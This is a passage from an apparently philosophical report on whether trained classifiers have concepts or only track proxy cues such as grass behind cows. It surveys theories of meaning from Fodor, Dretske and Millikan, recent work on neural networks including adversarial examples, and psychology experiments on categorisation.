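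Another objection concerns proxy cues. Suppose that dogs triggered the symbol only through one kind of retinal image. If dogs came to look different, they would no longer trigger the symbol, but the image still would. The connection with dogs would therefore depend on the connection with the image, so the symbol would mean the image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this supposition unrealistic, since dogs have many looks and also make sounds. When the symbol has many triggers, the other connections don't all depend on any single image. But then it is hard to find any connection on which all the others depend, even the one with dogs.

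### Theories, botanists and litmus paper

Margolis doesn't think Fodor's theory is entirely correct, but he adopts it as the best developed of its kind and asks what makes the connection hold. No basic law of nature links protons to thoughts about protons, so something else, usually a body of beliefs, has to carry the influence from one to the other. Margolis calls whatever does this a *sustaining mechanism*. He pictures a concept as a file, much like O'Shaughnessy and Sprevak's container. The file gets the label "cat" from its connection with cats, and its entries matter only because they sustain that connection. Two people can therefore have quite different entries and both have the concept CAT.

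For a physicist, the mechanism is a theory. She knows what protons should do in a particular experiment and infers that one is present when the results fit. Most people have no such theory about most things, so they rely on others. Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still talk about elms because he used the word for whatever botanists, who can tell the two apart, would call an elm. He called this a division of linguistic labour. He thought that everyone to whom gold matters has to learn the word "gold", but only some of them have to know how to test for it.

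Fodor thought Putnam was too modest. "I can tell acids from bases; I use the litmus test to do so," he wrote, and in the same way he could tell elms from beeches by asking a botanist. Litmus paper turns red in acid, so anyone who has some can answer a hard question about the liquid by looking at the colour of the paper. The colour is a proxy cue for acid, as a rash is for measles. Fodor adds that he dips the paper in order to form true beliefs about acids. A child who likes turning the paper red could sort bottles of liquid in the same way without thinking about acids.

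Tyler Burge took the point about experts further in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). He describes a man who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts, but who also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this can't be right, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. He accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge argues that the man had the concept of arthritis all along, despite his partial understanding, because he spoke the same language as his doctor and deferred to her on what the word covered. On this view, his belief about his thigh was a false belief about arthritis rather than a true one about some wider complaint.

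On this view, whether the trainee has COW could depend on how he understands the word. If he realises that "cow" is other people's word for something, that he has learned only a rule of thumb for it, and that a farmer could correct him, then he is hardly worse off than Putnam with his elms, and he has COW. If he thinks "cow" is simply his employer's word for grass, he doesn't. Burge allows for such cases, noting that we wouldn't take someone who called a fruit drink "orangutan" to believe that he was drinking apes. The trainee would label all thousand photographs the same way in either case, so we could tell which was true only when somebody corrected him.

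### Signs with something behind them

The farmer has no theory of cattle genetics and seldom needs to ask an expert. She knows what cows look and sound like. Margolis calls such a collection of easily noticed, reliable signs a *syndrome*. The syndrome for cats includes their shape, the way they walk and the noises they make.

A syndrome alone isn't enough for having the concept, because there are fakes. A toy can look very much like a skunk, and someone could alter a real skunk to look like a cat. A person who had only the cat syndrome would respond to the altered skunk just as she does to cats, and we would have no reason to say that her concept was of cats rather than of things that look like cats. So Margolis adds the belief that something hidden makes a thing a cat and also causes the signs. The person doesn't have to know what it is. The psychologists Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony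 named this outlook *psychological essentialism*, and experiments suggest that children have it by the age of three or four, perhaps even at two.

Someone may believe that an animal is a cat only if it has whatever makes cats look and sound as they do. When she first sees a skunk altered to look like a cat, she calls it a cat, as anybody would. If she then finds out that it lacks this underlying property, she stops calling it a cat. So disguised skunks can make her think CAT only while she takes them for cats, which is the asymmetry that Fodor's theory requires.

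Margolis also uses retraction to work out what a concept covers. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. A scientist who learns that a sample is XYZ and stops calling it water has a concept that covers only H2O. If she can tell the two apart but still calls both water, her concept WATER probably covers both. People tend to treat jade this way, calling both minerals jade even after they learn the difference.

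A plausible difference between using a cue as evidence and merely responding to it is the belief that members of the category share something besides the cue. A farmer who says "cow" when she sees a shape on grass believes that cows have something in common besides where they stand, while a trainee who thinks "cow" means grass does not.

Margolis's account also seems to escape the charge of circularity that Fodor brought against other accounts. Taking back "cow" because the thing isn't a cow requires already having the concept COW. But a child who sees bees for the first time only has to think that something hidden makes *these* things look the way they do. She attaches information about their shape and other obvious features to a mental symbol she hasn't used before, which becomes her concept BEE. She does need some idea of kinds and hidden causes, which Margolis allows may be innate.

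Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, doubts that a belief in "something hidden" is specific enough. If intelligent reptiles on a planet without mammals synthesised a liquid chemically identical to cow's milk, Cain thinks it wouldn't be milk, because no animal had produced it to feed its young. Yet the liquid that cows on Putnam's Twin Earth gave their calves would be milk, even though it would be largely XYZ. A child who looks at her glass and thinks "whatever makes this stuff what it is" hasn't specified whether she means its chemistry or its origin. Similarly, Cain believes that being a dog is partly a matter of descending from animals that people bred for their own purposes, so a child who had only biology in mind might end up with a concept that also covered wolves and foxes. To get the right concepts, children would need several notions of a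 hidden nature and some way of knowing which one to apply.

Plenty of people would probably use what the reptiles produce as milk and call it milk, while others would not. This disagreement helps Cain's argument, because it means that people who all believe in something hidden would still retract in different cases. Retraction shows that a person is looking past the signs, but finding out what she is looking for takes many more cases.

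The trainee could also learn to retract an answer by following a second rule. His employer could tell him to say "cow" when he sees grass, unless somebody mentions a hump. He would then take back his answer about a camel, but he would still know only about grass and humps. Unlike him, a believer in hidden natures is ready to change her mind on evidence that nobody listed in advance. She would take back "cow" if she saw a zip along the animal's belly, or if the photographer admitted using a model. A good test would therefore use evidence that the trainee's rules don't anticipate.

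### Does this ask too much of infants and animals?

The belief that something hidden causes the visible signs of a kind is fairly sophisticated. It would be surprising if an eight-month-old baby had it, and more surprising if a pigeon did.

Margolis's theory doesn't strictly require them to believe in hidden natures. That belief isn't part of CAT. It is only one way to sustain the concept's connection with cats, and any other way would do as well. But by his reasoning, an animal that had only a syndrome would always respond to fakes and cats in the same way, and so would have a concept only of cat-like things. That may be right for some animals, but it seems harsh on a baby who recognises her mother by face, voice and smell and has no views about hidden natures.

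Retraction may require less than the belief does. A dog growls at a coat on a hat stand, sniffs it, and loses interest. The dog has let one sign overrule another, and we needn't suppose it has any opinion about what makes something an intruder. But it may just have a compound rule, like the trainee with his humps, and respond to things that both look and smell like a person. Experiments would have to show whether animals can notice their own mistakes in any richer sense.

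Retraction also applies to more concepts than the belief in hidden natures does. Nobody believes that something hidden inside uncles makes them uncles, but a person will take back "uncle" on learning that the man is only a friend of the family. If either is to serve as a criterion for concepts of every sort, it should be retraction, and the belief in hidden natures is then one explanation of why people retract.

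### Learning new cues for the same thing

Dretske looked for something a simpler creature could have. His 1986 paper "Misrepresentation" discusses marine bacteria with tiny internal magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so the bacteria swim down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. An experimenter with a bar magnet can make them swim up into that water instead. Slater (1990) goes through the argument in detail in *Naturalizing Semantics*.

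If the magnets' function is to indicate where the oxygen is, they misinformed the bacteria, but if it is to indicate the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, they worked perfectly. One might object that the magnets evolved only because the field led to safe water. Dretske replied that they do help the bacteria avoid oxygen, but by indicating the field. The bacteria have only this one cue for oxygen, and nothing in them distinguishes the oxygen from the cue. Dretske found no principled way to choose between the two descriptions of the magnets' function, and concluded that so simple an organism has no clear capacity to get things wrong.

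Suppose an animal that can learn has an internal state, R, that makes it run away from some danger. At first only a bright light triggers R, but then a tone regularly accompanies the light, and the animal comes to run at the tone as well. R can't have the function of indicating the light, because the tone now triggers R in the dark. Nor can its function be to indicate "the light or the tone", since the animal may later learn to run at a smell. Dretske argues that a function needs something constant to indicate, and here the danger is constant while the list of cues is not. Each new cue comes to trigger R only by being a sign of the danger, so R has accompanied the danger throughout. R therefore represents the danger, and when the tone sounds by accident, the animal has made a mistake.

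This is perhaps the best argument that a cue can be enough. The animal uses only proxy cues, but it still represents what they indicate, because it can replace any of them with another.

Slater has doubts about almost every step, including how reliable a natural sign has to be. Dretske says that a ringing doorbell means somebody is at the door, because squirrels and woodpeckers don't ring doorbells. Slater imagines a retired behaviourist who trains pigeons to ring them, and asks at what point, as more of the pigeons get loose in the neighbourhood, the ringing would stop meaning a visitor. Slater thinks the answer depends on how much one wants visitors and on whether one has a better way of detecting them, whereas Dretske wanted an objective relation.

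Slater also cites experiments by Robert Rescorla in which two groups of rats got a shock every time they heard a certain tone. One group also got shocks without the tone, and those rats didn't learn to fear the tone. So an animal may not learn to use a cue that always comes with danger if the danger often comes without the cue.

Someone could also reply to Dretske that R indicates something constant between it and the danger, namely "whatever cue the animal has learned so far". One could answer that running away from tones does the animal no good in itself, so indicating the cue would be an odd function for R. But that answer brings back the problem of the rabbits, whose neurons could have the function of indicating either dogs or dog look-alikes. Slater concludes that the appeal to learning fails, and Stich worries more generally that indication and function won't give thoughts contents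 as precise as Dretske needs.

The problem is still open. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that no existing account solves it and offers his own. A contributor to an online debate, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, defends the whole project as incomplete rather than wrong, and expects neuroscientists and psychologists to fill in the details.

On Dan Lloyd's theory, a device that never learned could represent a thing by requiring several independent signs of it to agree. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, describes Lloyd's example, a simple device called Squint that has to move towards light. Squint has two slightly unreliable light detectors whose fields of view overlap, and it moves forward only when both fire. A single light in the overlap will set off both, and so will two separate lights, one in each field. Lloyd rules out the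 two lights because they aren't one natural event and are less likely, so on his theory the signal represents a single light in the overlap. Aizawa argues that Lloyd's conditions for representation are too weak and give the wrong content in many cases.

### Many ways of recognising a cow

Ruth Millikan also thinks that having many cues matters, because a concept's purpose is to let a person use on one occasion what she learned on another. In *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000) she describes a concept of a kind, a stuff or an individual as an ability to reidentify it. The farmer learned years ago that a cow with a new calf may charge. To use that knowledge, she has to recognise cows when she meets them, but it doesn't matter how. She can recognise them by their shape, by their lowing in the fog, or by a neighbour's shout that there's a cow in the lane, which Millikan would count as another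 way of recognising a cow.

None of these ways of recognising cows is privileged. A blind farmer and a deaf farmer could have the same concept while sharing very few of them. Every way sometimes fails, and Millikan uses the history of the ability to explain why these failures count as errors. The farmer kept and refined the ability because it worked with cows, so it fails to serve its purpose when it leads the farmer to mistake a camel in the fog for a cow.

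On this view, saying "cow" in response to a shape on grass is a legitimate way of using COW, as long as it gives access to the same information as the other ways of identifying cows. When the farmer does it, she can draw on everything she knows about cows. The trainee has the same habit but no information about cows to draw on. Millikan doesn't set a minimum number of ways to identify something, but if someone has only one, it is hard to see what besides its history could make it an ability to track the animal rather than the cue.

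### What the classifier's "cow" would mean

According to the philosopher Robert Rupert's *best test theory*, which covers only natural kinds, a symbol refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at setting it off. The classifier outputs "cow" for 95% of the cows in the test set, but for every photograph with grass in it. If grass counts as a natural kind, then "cow" refers to grass, which is slightly more efficient than cows at setting it off. But the theory counts over a creature's whole life, so the result would be very different for the farmer, who has looked at thousands of empty fields without thinking COW.

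Asymmetric dependence gives two opposite answers, depending on when we ask. The first applies to the trained network as it is now, with its weights fixed. If an engineer altered the weights so that grass had no effect, cows would have no effect either. If cows appeared only on beaches, they would stop producing "cow", but grass would still produce it. The connection with cows therefore depends on the connection with grass, and the output means GRASS. It may even mean only a certain green texture, which a carpet could have as well as a field, because a classifier with a single cue comes very close to the case that the Encyclopedia called unrealistic, in which everything passes through one kind of image.

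The network responds to grass with "cow" because the training photographs with that label mostly showed cows, and the cows were standing on grass. If they had been standing on snow, the network could have learned to rely on snow instead. The connection between grass and the output therefore depends historically on cows, and the output means COW.

Fodor's third condition gives the first answer, and the reason for it applies here too. If history could make the classifier's output mean COW, it could also make a dog's salivation mean food. Dretske and Millikan do allow history to count, but they could say that the function of salivation is to prepare the dog to eat, not to inform it about anything.

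But even the history doesn't clearly show that the classifier's "cow" means cow. *Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6*, a set of teaching notes, simplifies an objection that Robert Cummins made to Dretske's later work. A creature named Buster learns to flee from stinging things called furms, but models of furms also trigger the internal state that makes him flee. That state only ever indicated furms-or-models, so we can't explain its role in Buster by saying that it indicates furms. Similarly, the classifier's "cow" always correlated more closely with grass than with cows. Its connection to cows comes through the labels, which were written by people who could already recognise a cow, so the meaning comes from the users, as it does with the doorbell.

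The labels don't give the classifier the kind of deference Putnam had, because he was prepared to ask a botanist about the next tree, while a network with fixed weights has no means of consulting anyone about the next photograph. It also can't retract a classification, since it always gives the same picture the same label.

On Dretske's argument, what the network's output represents depends on whether training continues. While the weights are fixed, the list of cues is closed and contains only grass. The network is then like the bacteria, and we could describe its output as an indicator of grass that has been right every time. But suppose the engineers continue training with correctly labelled pictures of camels on grass and cows on beaches, and the network shifts from grass to horns. They add antelopes, and it shifts to another cue. Cows remain constant while the cues change from round to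 round, so by Dretske's reasoning the output represents cows, and did so even in the first round, when the network still relied on grass.

This implies, oddly, that two networks could have identical weights and give the same output for every possible picture, yet only one would represent cows, because somebody is still training it. On Fodor's theory they couldn't differ in what they represent, since the same dependencies hold in both. Dretske could try to soften the result by letting past learning count as well. He would probably want to do that anyway, since an old dog that can't learn any new signs of danger surely still represents danger.

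The dog still differs from the network in that it learns from the danger itself, which hurts it whichever sign came first. The network learns from labels, so what stays the same from round to round is whatever the labellers call a cow. If they label plastic cows as cows, the network will learn to do the same. A program that steered a milking robot and adjusted its weights according to whether it got any milk would be closer to Dretske's animal, though its concept might exclude bulls and cover only things that give milk.

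## What philosophers have said about trained networks

The theories in the last two sections come from work on people and animals, so applying them to a classifier takes some guesswork. Several philosophers have written directly about trained networks. They discuss many of the same experiments, and the same picture of a panda, but disagree about whether such networks have concepts.

### A light that blinks at stop signs

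Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine StopSignDetector, a program trained for self-driving cars that blinks a small red light when the car's camera shows a stop sign ahead. What the blinking means does not seem to depend only on what the programmer wants it to mean. Suppose the programmer decides, without changing the code, that the light will now announce giraffes. It would be odd to conclude that the car now has an inaccurate giraffe detector.

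Another view, which Cappelen and Dever call "No-Content-Just-Evidence", is that the blinking light is evidence of a stop sign in the way that smoke is evidence of fire, but doesn't mean anything. A driver can reasonably believe there is a sign ahead because the device is reliable. If this view is right, there is no need to ask whether the device has the concept STOP SIGN, and many engineers would probably be content not to ask.

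Cappelen and Dever reply that this view takes for granted that the device reliably detects stop signs. All we know is that the light responds to some structural property of the pictures, which they call S. It is probably a relation among pixel values too complicated for anyone to grasp or put into words. The engineers trained the network on one pile of pictures with stop signs and another without, and most of the first pile has S while most of the second lacks it. A great many properties fit that description. Two networks trained on the same pictures can classify new ones slightly differently, so they must respond to different properties, which may have little in common beyond the pictures tried so far. Cappelen and Dever therefore ask why we should expect the next stop sign to have S.

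As it stands, this argument proves too much. Engineers also run i.i.d. tests, and if a test uses *n* pictures, Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the result can be:

P(|measured error rate − true error rate| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nt*²)

With 10,000 pictures, the chance that the measured rate is off by two percentage points or more is at most 2e^(−8), or about 0.0007. So a good score is an excellent reason to expect S and stop signs to go together in further pictures *from the same source*. It doesn't give the same assurance for pictures from a different country or camera, or for signs that somebody has tampered with.

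### Pandas and gibbons

Cappelen and Dever support their argument with *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a network changes its answer though a person would not. A few bits of coloured tape, or noise too faint for people to see, may be enough to make a network misread a stop sign. In the best-known case, from 2014, a network labelled a picture "panda" with fair confidence, then labelled it "gibbon" with even more confidence after Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues added some faint noise.

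The noise looks random but isn't. Training reduces the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the output is, by adjusting the weights. To make an adversarial example, one leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to increase the loss. If *x* is the list of pixel values and *L* the loss, each value moves by a small amount ε in whichever direction makes *L* larger:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

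Such tiny changes matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a network adds up 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every pixel value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total would increase it by 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only about 0.04.

We would naturally say that the network mistook a panda for a gibbon. Cappelen and Dever point out that defenders of the evidence view can't say this, because an output without content can't be mistaken. Those defenders would have to say that the tape on the stop sign showed that the device was detecting S all along, so they could no longer call it a stop sign detector.

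Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes later results in which networks trained on adversarial examples resisted others of the same kind. In a 2019 study, however, such networks still failed on other kinds, such as pictures with simulated snow or fog, and heavier snow wasn't always worse for them. The pictures were hard for the networks for different reasons than they would be for a person. Newer networks may do better.

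Cappelen and Dever conclude that S is the real cause of the blinking, and that its match with stop signs in the training pictures is a kind of coincidence. But the sign and S can both be causes. If light from the sign gives the picture S, then S is a link in a causal chain from the sign to the blinking, as the retinal image is a link between a dog and the thought of a dog. If S is instead a feature of the roadside behind most stop signs, the match really is accidental. Adversarial examples don't show which of these is the case. Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues argued in 2019 that such examples exploit features that often do predict the right label in new, unaltered pictures but are easy to disturb. On their account, S could be easy to disturb even if its match with stop signs is not a coincidence.

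### Meaning from outside the network

Cappelen and Dever themselves think that the blinking does have content, but that we can't find out what it is by studying how the network works. They compare content to the value of money. No one could discover why a dollar bill is valuable by examining its threads, because its value depends on what people do with it. They think what an output means likewise depends on its history and surroundings.

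Cappelen and Dever start from Saul Kripke's account of names. Somebody gives a thing a name, others pick up the name and intend to use it for the same thing, and a speaker much later in this chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman while knowing hardly anything about him. A network has no such intentions and never names anything, so Cappelen and Dever look to its training instead. In their main example, a bank's program labels a loan applicant "high risk". They propose that the output means *high risk* because the engineers trained the network on cases that people had already marked as high or low risk.

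By this reasoning, the blinking light means that there is a stop sign, and the grass classifier's output "cow" means *cow*, so the classifier is wrong about the 50 cue-conflict cases. Asymmetric dependence led to the opposite conclusion for a network with fixed weights.

One could object, as Fodor did to Dretske, that the training doesn't determine whether the output means *cow* or *cow on grass*. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the people who labelled the photographs would also have called a cow on a beach a cow. Their general principle for adapting theories of meaning to machines is to prefer the theory that leaves us, the interpreters, knowing the most. This doesn't obviously favour the interpretation *cow*, because the classifier is right about all thousand photographs if "cow" means *grass* and "camel" means *sand*, but about only 950 if they mean *cow* and *camel*. But the principle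 is for choosing a general theory, and we might still learn more across all the systems we use from a theory that takes meanings from the training labels.

Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the classifier has the concept COW. Their theory is about what outputs mean, and an output can mean *cow* even if the network can't do anything else involving cows.

### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge focuses more on what happens inside the network. He argues that networks develop *functional concept proxies*, which are internal stand-ins for concepts. "Proxy" has a different meaning in "proxy cue", where it refers to a sign of the category, as grass is a sign of cows.

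Boge calls *x* a proxy for *y*, relative to a set of contexts, if *x* plays the same roles as *y* in all of those contexts but fails to in at least one context outside the set. A colleague who votes on your behalf at a meeting is your proxy there, but doesn't do the rest of your job. For concepts, the contexts are tasks and the roles are causal, so a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks *T*, is anything that plays all the causal roles of a concept in every task in *T* but fails to in at least one task outside *T*.

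Suppose the task *T* is to label photographs in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. Whatever part of the classifier responds to grass then leads to the right label, as the concept COW does in a farmer. It would fail with a cow on a beach, but *T* includes no such photographs, so it is a functional concept proxy for COW relative to *T*.

A referee asked Boge whether a linear regression model with a term for socio-economic status would have a functional concept proxy for socio-economic status, and whether an automatic door with an electric eye would have one for PERSON. Boge answered "presumably yes" to both, but only because people had built them in. He thinks deep networks are special because they develop such proxies themselves during training. He intends the definition to be permissive. With a small enough *T*, almost anything that responds selectively will satisfy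 it, so the informative question about a network is how large *T* is.

Boge doesn't want networks to fail by definition, so he starts from modest accounts of concepts, such as Camp's. He still has two main reasons for not calling these stand-ins concepts. He mentions that some philosophers tie representation to consciousness, and he sees little evidence of consciousness in networks. He relies more on the fact that concepts can grow. A student starting a course on epigenetics may know only that the word sounds like "genetics", and later connect it with prions, diabetes and antibiotics. Boge thinks a network with a fixed set of connections, trained to reduce one fixed measure of error, has little opportunity for this.

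His other reason is the kind of mistakes networks make. One image-generating network sometimes put greyish-violet smudges in its pictures of bedrooms, and researchers removed them by switching off the units responsible. Boge argues that nobody with the concept BED would connect beds with smudges, and that if smudges are as meaningful to the network as beds, it is doubtful that anything is. He draws a similar conclusion from adversarial examples. If an escaped convict got past a police officer by putting on a little make-up, we wouldn't explain this by saying the officer had alien concepts.

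The smudges seem too small a fault to support this conclusion, since someone who draws a bed with a leaking pen also leaves smudges, and we would blame the pen. The argument from adversarial examples is stronger, but there is some evidence against it. In experiments by Zhou and Firestone (2019), people could predict which wrong label a network would give to an adversarial picture. The philosopher Cameron Buckner adds that the comparison with people may be unfair, because a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "a panda with something odd about it". Boge replies that these experiments covered only those adversarial pictures that happen to suit human vision.

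### Real patterns without a name

Boge also worries about the opposite of Clever Hans, which he calls "Actually Smart Hans". This is a network that succeeds because it tracks something real that no human has a concept of.

His examples come from physics. Raban Iten and his colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict a pendulum's future position from its past positions. All the information had to pass through a layer of three units. After training, the activity of one unit matched the pendulum's damping constant and another's matched its spring constant, while the third did almost nothing. Nobody had given the network either quantity. But the researchers recognised the two constants only because they already knew what to plot the activity against. If a unit had tracked a quantity unknown to physics, they might not have recognised it from the plots.

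In a study of simulated particle collisions, Chang and colleagues (2018) suspected that their network was using the mass of a decayed particle, which could be calculated from the network's inputs. To check, they weighted the collisions to make the distribution of masses flat, so that mass no longer separated the interesting collisions from the rest. In one of their two models, the network's performance fell to chance. Researchers can run this test only on quantities they have already thought of.

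Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, take the same possibility seriously. They imagine a community where people have begun to die younger. A program searches medical records, weather data, traffic and much else, and finds a factor common to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. There may be no word for this factor, but people could introduce one and use it for whatever the program picks out.

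This complicates the idea of a proxy cue, because a cue is a proxy only relative to some category. S is at best a proxy for stop signs, but it is a perfect guide to the category of things with S. Since the same is trivially true of any property, tracking an unnamed category is interesting only if the category is useful for something else. The spring constant is useful because it helps to predict how the pendulum will move next, while an arbitrary pattern of pixels that happens to separate two piles of photographs probably has no further use.

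### More generous views

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) adopts a deliberately undemanding account of concept possession, which requires neither consciousness nor mental states. The account distinguishes a concept's *extension*, the things that fall under it, from its meaning. A network captures the extension of CAT if its internal activity separates cats from other things. It captures some of the meaning if it also represents some of the relevant inferential relations, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs.

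Räz thinks there is evidence that networks learn such relations. One network learned to label scenes such as airfields and hangars, and some of its units came to respond to planes, apparently because planes help it recognise both. However, Räz is much more cautious about saying which concept a network has learned. Where people see a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Researchers who match units against a fixed list of concepts will also get a best match even if the right concept isn't on the list.

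By this standard, the grass classifier has part of the extension of COW, but it is hard to say whether it has any of the meaning. It connects grass with cows, but that connection only reflects where cows tend to be, and nothing in the training distinguishes it from the connection between cows and horns. Räz's account needs a way to determine which inferential relations belong to a concept's meaning, which is the difficulty Fodor raised for Brandom.

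Buckner tries to explain how networks come to have general representations. Empiricist philosophers held that people get general ideas by abstracting from experience, but they struggled to explain how. John Locke, for example, wanted a general idea of a triangle that was not specifically equilateral or scalene. Buckner thinks that convolutional networks, a type often used for images, show how this could work. They detect small patterns across the whole picture and pool the results, repeating this over many steps so that a pattern's exact position matters less and less. Quite different pictures of a chair can then produce similar activity. Buckner calls this process "transformational abstraction" and, according to Boge, takes it to produce "conceptualizations".

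*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further, describing networks as doing "conceptual engineering" when they learn to represent fur or car windows without being told to. But grass also varies in colour, length and position, and a network that has learned to ignore these differences has abstracted from its examples just as successfully. Buckner's account may explain how a network gets a general representation, but it doesn't settle whether that representation is of cows or of grass.

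Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, set more detailed conditions. They discuss a "feature" that researchers at Anthropic found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, a pattern of internal activity connected with the Golden Gate Bridge. They ask four things about it:

1. *Sensitivity*: does it become active when the bridge comes up? It does so for descriptions in several languages, and also for pictures.
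2. *Specificity*: does it respond to anything else? It responds weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks, but most strongly only to this one.
3. *Causal role*: does it affect what the model does? When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it *was* the Golden Gate Bridge.
4. *Correctness*: can it be wrong? Beckmann and Queloz suggest that it can, because training selected it for a function, and it can fail to perform that function.

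The grass classifier passes the first test fairly well, since its "cow" output is active for 95% of the cows. It passes the third, and on their account of function it arguably passes the fourth. It clearly fails the second, specificity, because a camel on grass activates the output just as strongly as a cow does. Specificity is therefore the test that mainly rules out a proxy cue, but the result depends on the examples used, and the classifier would pass if the only non-cows tested were camels on sand.

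The bridge feature also responds to many different cues for the bridge, in both words and pictures, which is what Millikan would look for. The feature is much better evidence of a concept than anything in the grass classifier. Boge expected the case for concepts to strengthen once systems took in several kinds of input. But Beckmann and Queloz add that sophisticated features exist alongside crude statistical shortcuts in the same model. A model could have an excellent feature for the bridge and still answer a particular question by relying on a common string of words.

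### Four kinds of feature

So far, this report has used "proxy cue" for anything from a cow's outline to the grass behind it. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) uses the example of a network that tells sweaters from shoes to make some useful distinctions. The cow examples in the table are this report's own.

| Kind of feature | Sweaters and shoes | Cows and camels |
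|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Shape | Nothing visible in a photograph |
| Likely cue that people also use | Pleats, shoelaces | Horns, hump |
| Likely cue that people don't use | Fine texture typical of sweaters | Fine texture of the coat |
| Spurious, specific to the data | Certain colours or backgrounds | The signature of a photographer who took only cows |

Only features of the first kind are constitutive, and for an animal the camera doesn't capture them. The other three kinds are proxy cues, but they fail in different circumstances. An animal on a beach still has its horns and hump. Its texture is still there too, though faint noise may disturb it. The signature disappears when someone else takes the photographs.

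Grass doesn't fit neatly into any row. It is a likely cue that people use, as the farmer does, when the photographs come from her part of the world, but it is spurious for photographs from elsewhere.

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably use features of all four kinds. Engineers often adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, which would hardly work if the network had learned only spurious features. Adversarial examples suggest that networks also use cues that people don't.

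He sees two further faults in how networks use their cues. First, they don't rank cues properly. A panda with a slightly gibbon-like texture still has the shape of a panda, and a person would go by the shape. Ranking cues properly is close to retraction, since it lets better evidence overrule worse. Second, networks ignore causes. In a 2019 study of a model that assessed loan applications, buying a bird could make an applicant eligible. People with more pets may repay their loans more often, but buying a pet doesn't make anyone more creditworthy.

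### Proxies for social categories

A bank can delete race from its data, but a network may use zip codes, incomes and arrest records instead, since they all correlate with race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, notes that it is far from obvious what makes a variable a proxy for race. A large part of anyone's file would count if correlation were enough, but very little would if the programmer had to intend it, because programs often pick up social patterns from their training data without programmers trying to include them, as Johnson explains in *Algorithmic Bias*.

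The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson has also given a talk on the question, which YFile, a news site at York University, announced as "Proxies Aren't Intentional, They're Intentional". The title plays on two senses of "intentional". A proxy can be *about* something, which is the philosopher's sense, without being deliberate. By Johnson's criterion, roughly, a program uses zip codes as a proxy for race if discrimination by race helps to explain whom it selects.

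Suppose two banks in different towns use networks that mark down applicants from a zip code where most residents are Black. In the first town, the area floods, and floods make people default. In the second, loan officers used to turn down Black applicants, and the network learned from their decisions. The correlation between zip code and race could be the same in both towns, but only in the second does race explain why the network marks down applicants from that zip code.

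By the same criterion, the grass classifier uses grass as a proxy for cows, since its rule includes grass only because cows were standing on it. Using this proxy still seems to fall short of having the concept COW. The second bank's network may discriminate by race, and we may have good reason to say so, even though it can use race only to lower a score.

### Which disagreements are about the word

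Räz and Boge would expect much the same behaviour from a given network. Both accept that its internal states can track things such as fur and planes, and that adversarial examples are a real failure. Räz calls these states concepts because his standard for concepts is low, while Boge, whose standard is somewhat higher, calls them functional concept proxies. Most of this disagreement would disappear if they agreed on a definition. A shared definition would also resolve most of the disagreement between Freiesleben, who calls textures "non-human concepts", and Boge, who would describe them as correlations among pixels.

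Cappelen and Dever's disagreement with those who look inside the network is substantive. Suppose again that two networks have identical weights, but that engineers trained one on stop signs and the other got its weights by an extraordinary accident. No experiment on these networks could settle the disagreement. On Cappelen and Dever's theory, only the first network's light means that there is a stop sign. On Räz's account, the two have the same concepts because the same activity goes on in both. Beckmann and Queloz are somewhere in between, because their first three tests would give the same results for both networks, but the fourth depends on how the network got its weights.

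Boge's claim that networks can't enrich their representations differs from the others because experiments could show it is wrong. Networks have already been adapted successfully to new tasks, which counts against a strong version of the claim. He could reply that engineers do the adapting, by retraining the network. A harder test would be to tell a system something new about cows, without changing its weights, and see whether it uses that information in tasks nobody had connected with it.

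## Experiments and case studies with people

The arguments so far rely on guesses about what people would say about silent dogs, altered skunks and liquids from other planets. Psychologists have put similar cases to children and adults, who can also explain their answers. In the usual experiment, a researcher presents a cue-conflict case, such as a raccoon that looks like a skunk, and records whether people categorise it by the cue or by something else. Other researchers have studied people who cannot use the cue, such as people blind from birth who know a lot about colour.

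### Odd numbers and grandmothers

Everyone agrees on what makes a number odd, so odd numbers are a good way to test whether people's judgments of examples differ from what they take the category to be. Sharon Armstrong and her colleagues, whose subjects thought 8 a better even number than 34, also asked about odd numbers and fruit. Asplin (1998) reports their results in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*. On a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one), people gave 3 an average rating of 1.6 as an odd number and 447 a rating of 3.7. For fruit, a cherry got 1.7 and a coconut 4.8. The researchers then asked whether it made sense to talk about degrees of membership in each category. Everybody said no for odd numbers, but 57% said yes for fruit.

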